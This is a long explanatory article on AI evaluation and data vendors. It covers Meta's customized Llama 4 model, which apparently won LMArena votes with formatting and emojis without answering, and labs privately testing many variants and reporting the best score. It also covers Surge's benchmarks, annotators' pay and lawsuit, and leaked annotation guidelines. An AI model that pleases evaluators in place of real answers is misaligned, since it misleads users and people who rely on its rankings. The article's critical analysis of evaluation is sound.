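Meta is the clearest case of a lab tuning a model to voters' taste. In April 2025 it entered a customized version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. According to Surge, when this version was asked what time it was, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never answered. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's match-ups for review and added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please human voters.

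In remarks quoted by Willison, Mark Zuckerberg later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower. This is the best evidence for Chen's thesis, since Meta won votes by tuning for them but did not end up with a model it wanted to release. Zuckerberg added that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a great model but nowhere near the top. Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* makes a similar point about the whole Claude Sonnet line.

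Some critics object to how LMArena treats labs, a separate problem from careless voting. Even with expert voters, a lab could enter many versions and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million match-ups involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4, and that labs didn't have to publish every score.

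When someone picks the best of many scores, luck tends to inflate the result. If 27 equally good versions each have a typical random error of 10 points, the luckiest will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh's team also found that LMArena showed some labs' models far more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of a day's match-ups, about ten times the maximum for a lab such as the Allen Institute for AI. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.

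LMArena data is useful for training. When Singh's team raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from LMArena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after its model appeared there less often than it expected.

Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this fades as new votes come in. It said a figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen themselves. It also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and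 uses a language model as judge, so the training result may not carry over to human votes.

One dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Singh's team had counted fully open-source models separately from those with downloadable weights, and the two groups add up to 38.6% in its published figures. Arena agreed that models get unequal exposure because it shows the best ones more often, and said this gives visitors a better experience.

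Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions a lab could test, perhaps at three. Arena instead promised to state publicly that any lab may test several versions. It also promised that if a lab tested more than ten at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Under Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, an unreleased model's score stays preliminary until the model's public release. The lab must also promise to release the model within two weeks and must give Arena access to it for at least 30 days.

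Arena published its ranking code in February 2026, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains changes to its scoring. Both make the calculation easier to check, but a lab can still choose among its private versions. Arena also has commercial interests. Its cofounder Anastasios Angelopoulos calls the public leaderboard a loss leader and says, in Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, that labs can't pay to join it or to have a model removed.

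### Can anyone check Surge's own benchmarks?

Surge sells the expert judgment that it says LMArena lacks, so it benefits when labs lose faith in public votes. In 2026 it released its own series of benchmarks. The one most like LMArena in design is Hemingway-bench, which ranks models by their writing. Professional writers from Surge's workforce made over 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, rating them overall and on qualities such as creativity, truthfulness and humour. Surge says that EQ-Bench, a rival test with an AI judge, agreed with its experts as little as 43% of the time.

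By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* with 1118 points, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075. The models ranked second to twelfth have overlapping margins of error, so their order means little. Llama 4 Maverick came second to last of 35 models. Surge shows sample stories with the judges' reasons, so readers can decide whether they share the judges' taste. But the judges may share biases of their own, and Surge chose them partly by its own scores for their past work.

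Riemann-bench consists of 25 research-level mathematics problems, each with a single answer that a program can check, so scoring doesn't depend on taste. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Surge staff including Chen, reports that two experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was accepted. Each model tried every problem 100 times with search and coding tools. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6%. Newer models have since overtaken them, and Surge ranked Gemini 4 Neon first in November.

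The hundred attempts reduce the role of luck on each problem, but 25 problems are a small sample of mathematics. Surge keeps the problems private so that labs can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Surge's summaries of the results also differ. The paper says every leading model scored below 10% at launch, while a June post by Surge says below 40%.

Labs take these tests seriously. Anthropic cited Riemann-bench and GDP.pdf in June, in the safety and performance report for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. GDP.pdf tests whether models can work with professional documents such as leases and dosage tables, an area where Chen had complained that models were weak. OpenAI cited GDP.pdf in July, when its flagship GPT-5.6 model scored 30.7% on it. Anthropic is a Surge customer, so its citations are weaker evidence of the tests' quality than citations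 from a lab with no ties to Surge would be.

Surge also sells training material that can improve results on such tests. Surge AI reported in September that training the Kimi K2.7 model on GDP.pdf improved its results on GDPval, a separate test of professional work. This suggests that the model learned skills that apply beyond GDP.pdf. But Surge is selling material similar to the tests it writes, and some of the labs whose models are tested are its customers. A lab that buys from Surge could gain an advantage without seeing the test questions, because its model has trained on tasks written in the same style.

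DAYJOB: Tax is easier for outsiders to examine because Surge has put its data online. The test gives AI agents 50 assignments with 1,789 files, including tax returns, contracts and a photographed handwritten receipt. Tax experts wrote the tasks and scoring criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. In one task, a client asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a valuable tax break, but a good adviser would warn her that she could lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. Claude Opus gave the warning in all five attempts, and OpenAI's Astra gave it in none.

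According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with a pass rate of 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at all 50 tasks, they passed 27, 24 and 23 times out of 250, so their order could easily be luck. The rates are low partly because work that meets 90% of the criteria counts as a failure.

Public data can leak into training, but outsiders can check it for errors. OpenAI originally estimated, for example, that fewer than 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset that Surge helped build, had serious errors. Chizhov and colleagues cite a later audit by other researchers that found such errors in at least 5%. Nobody outside Surge can audit Riemann-bench unless Surge lets them see the problems.

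## Who does the labeling, and what are the disputes over pay, status and security?

Many of the people who produce Surge's data know their client as DataAnnotation. DataAnnotation is a Surge subsidiary, but Contrary Research reports that its site doesn't mention Surge by name. Unlike the visitors who vote on LMArena, these workers must qualify for the work and are paid for it.

Applicants who pass the entry test can choose from the projects open to them, but may have to read long instructions or take another test before starting one. DataAnnotation pays by the hour or by the task. Surge uses hidden quizzes, so annotators cannot tell which answers will affect their access to future projects.

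Chen says Surge has more than a million annotators, but most of them can't be doing much work. If Surge had split all of its $1.2 billion in 2024 revenue equally among a million people, each would have received $1,200, which is 48 hours' pay at $25 an hour. The million probably includes many people who signed up and then did a few tasks or none.

### What the work pays

In August 2026 DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Contrary Research contrasts this with about $5 an hour at most competitors, which hire in poorer countries. But Surge's annotators come from about 50 countries, and the company hasn't published what a typical one earns.

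Some labelers have done well from the work. In April 2024 The New York Times described a flight attendant on unpaid leave who trained chatbots for DataAnnotation a few hours a day. She earned $20 to $40 an hour and made more than $10,000 between December and March. The hours suited her because she had a new baby. DataAnnotation has also sought people with particular skills. Nieman Lab found that it was one of the companies whose job postings listed journalists as preferred candidates.

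Advertised hourly rates can overstate what workers earn because some preparation is unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker called John describes spending two hours preparing for a project that never started. Someone who prepares for two unpaid hours and then works eight hours at $25 earns $20 an hour overall. The interviews mainly concern Outlier, a Scale AI platform, so they show that unpaid preparation is common in the industry but not how common it is at Surge.

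Annotators also complain that DataAnnotation closes accounts without explanation. Surge has a practical reason to say little, because telling people which hidden question they failed would help others pass. But without an explanation, an annotator who was wrongly flagged can't find the mistake and contest it. Surge hasn't published how many accounts it closes or how often it reverses a decision, so outsiders can't tell how widespread the problem is.

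*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on American data workers in general, describes similar complaints about low wages, waiting for work, unpaid training and loss of access. It also has a section on how much workers value flexible work. These findings are compatible because workers' circumstances differ. A parent with another income may like being able to stop at any time, while someone who pays rent from the same platform has to worry about the work running out.

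### Why the platform did not name its owner

In June 2023 Josh Dzieza's "Inside the AI Factory", published by New York magazine and The Verge, linked DataAnnotation to Surge. Surge would not answer questions that year about DataAnnotation's ownership and, according to Contrary Research, attributed its secrecy to clients' demands for confidentiality. In 2025 Chen gave another reason, saying Surge had been "too busy" to discuss its work externally.

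Confidentiality is a good reason not to tell annotators which lab they are working for, but a weaker reason to hide who owns the platform, because Surge could put its own name on the site without identifying any customer. The secrecy also meant that annotators could not easily look up the company that set their pay and judged their work.

### The lawsuit over employment status

On May 20, 2025, an annotator sued Surge and Chen in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of himself and other annotators. The central allegation is that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators as independent contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Misclassification would have denied them rights that California gives employees, including a minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks.

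In *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the annotator, says Surge required annotators to train and learn about projects without pay. The firm is seeking back wages, overtime, damages, penalties and a court order to stop the practice. Surge has said the suit is without merit. As of November 2026, no ruling or settlement was publicly known.

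The lawsuit is still a proposed class action, so a judge must decide whether it can represent all the annotators it is meant to cover. Clarkson says tens of thousands of Californians depend on work from Surge as their main source of income, but cites no source for that number in its announcement. The firm is looking for more clients, and filed a similar suit against Scale AI in December 2024.

The unpaid hours alone might not cost Surge much. If 20,000 Californians had each done ten hours of unpaid training and Surge had to pay them $25 an hour, the bill would be $5 million, or about 0.4% of its 2024 revenue, before overtime, interest and penalties. Having to treat annotators as employees from then on could matter much more.

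Claims could also cover work from most of Surge's history. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, workers generally have three years to claim under wage statutes and up to four for unfair business practices. A suit filed in May 2025 could therefore cover work done since May 2022 under wage statutes, or since as early as May 2021 for unfair business practices.

### How California decides who is a contractor

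California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independently established trade or occupation. Failing to prove any one of the three would make Surge's annotators employees. The state exempts some occupations, including certain freelance writers, editors and translators, and judges them by an older, more flexible test. Some annotators do similar work, so the parties may also argue about which annotators are exempt.

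To argue that it doesn't control annotators, Surge can point out that they work at home on their own computers and that DataAnnotation advertises work "on your own schedule". Clarkson replies that they have little or no say over their pay, deadlines, subject matter or type of project. In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, a short post for The Verge, Dzieza says the complaint alleges very tight control over both how and when contractors work. The hidden quizzes and detailed instructions support the annotators' case. Surge could answer that any customer may specify and inspect what it buys, but that answer becomes weaker the more its rules govern how annotators do the work.

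The requirement that the work be outside the company's usual business looks hardest for Surge to meet. Surge sells the judgments its annotators make, whereas a bakery that hires a plumber doesn't sell plumbing. Surge could argue that its real business is the software that finds, matches and checks annotators. But that argument is harder to make because Surge presents the expertise of its doctors, lawyers and other annotators as a reason to buy.

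Whether annotators have an independent trade depends on the person. A freelance editor with several clients has a better claim to one than a flight attendant earning extra money during a break from her job. Even a doctor with a private practice isn't clearly in the business of grading chatbots. These differences could also help Surge because a judge may be less willing to let one annotator represent thousands of others if their circumstances vary too much.

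### The safety guidelines

In July 2025 two news organisations separately found Surge documents that anyone could open online. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page guide called "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge had left public on Google Docs. The guide covered medical advice, sexual material, violence and hate speech, and showed annotators which requests a chatbot should answer. Surge took it down after Inc. contacted the company.

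The guide made fine distinctions. A chatbot had to refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general explanation if asked how people break into office buildings. It could describe how manufacturers make guns, but not how to make a 3D-printed one. It had to refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but could tell a harmless joke about gay people. It could never give medical advice and had to refer the user to a professional.

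Futurism objected that "illegal", one of the guide's standards, is vague because laws differ between countries. A burglar can also get around the office-building rule by changing "I" to "people". The rule limits the damage by keeping the answer general, but a model trained on such examples might learn to react to the wording more than the danger.

Surge told Inc. that the guide was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative. The stated age is hard to reconcile with the guide's last update on July 16, 2024, only a year earlier, though Surge may have meant the first version. Inc. reports that the guide was for contract workers but doesn't identify a model trained with it, so its effect on any public chatbot is unknown.

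The guide still shows how a vendor could change a model's behaviour without editing its code. Suppose annotators following their own opinions would split evenly over whether a chatbot should refuse a certain request. A reward model trained on their choices would score refusing and answering equally. If a written rule led 95% of them to prefer refusal, the reward model would score refusal about 2.9 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula, and training would push the chatbot towards refusing. Adding annotators would make that result more certain but wouldn't correct a bad rule.

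By contrast, this guide mostly favoured letting chatbots answer, including in doubtful cases. Its introduction told annotators that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. It said annotators who marked something unsafe but personally thought it was fine were probably "misreading the rules or overthinking it". Inc. doesn't establish whether Surge chose this policy or followed a customer's wishes.

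Annotators were told to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". The label meant only that such a claim didn't count as dangerous content. A chatbot can discuss an AI takeover without endangering anyone, whatever its makers think of the risk, so the instruction has drawn more criticism than it deserves. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher on digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that it reflected a "techno-solutionist" outlook, and Inc. took it to mean that superintelligent AI was no cause for concern.

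Le Bonniec is more convincing on the difficulty of the work. Annotators have to guess, often from one sentence, whether someone is curious or means harm, and he uses this to challenge the idea that they are unskilled.

### The list of websites for Claude

Business Insider found the other document, a spreadsheet for annotators working on Anthropic's Claude, in an open Google Drive folder. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that annotators could use when writing prompts and answers, including Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health. It barred more than 50 others, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the publisher Wiley.

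The list allows Harvard but not Stanford, which is hard to explain by reliability. Tom's Guide suspects that copyright or licensing was the reason, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. That is plausible for publishers, but neither Surge nor Anthropic has confirmed it. Surge took the spreadsheet offline after Business Insider raised the matter. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own.

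The list applied to the examples people wrote for later training, so Claude could still have learned from the barred publishers' work in the huge body of text used for its initial training. But the choice of sources can affect which facts and explanations annotators reward. If Anthropic's account is right, a contractor made that choice for Claude without the lab knowing.

That is a problem of oversight as well as security. A lab can test the finished model, but it may not notice a missing source or trace an odd refusal to a line in a vendor's instructions. Labs could ask to approve these instructions and keep a record of each version. This would also make it easier to determine who was responsible for a rule that became public.

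Scale AI, like Surge, was careless with its files. It had restricted access to its training documents earlier in 2025, after Business Insider reported that they were open to the public. Vendors have to get instructions to large numbers of contractors, and the easiest way is a link that anyone can open. The files in the two Surge stories were instructions. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that a breach at Mercor in March 2026 had allegedly exposed workers' personal data and led to at least seven proposed class actions within weeks.
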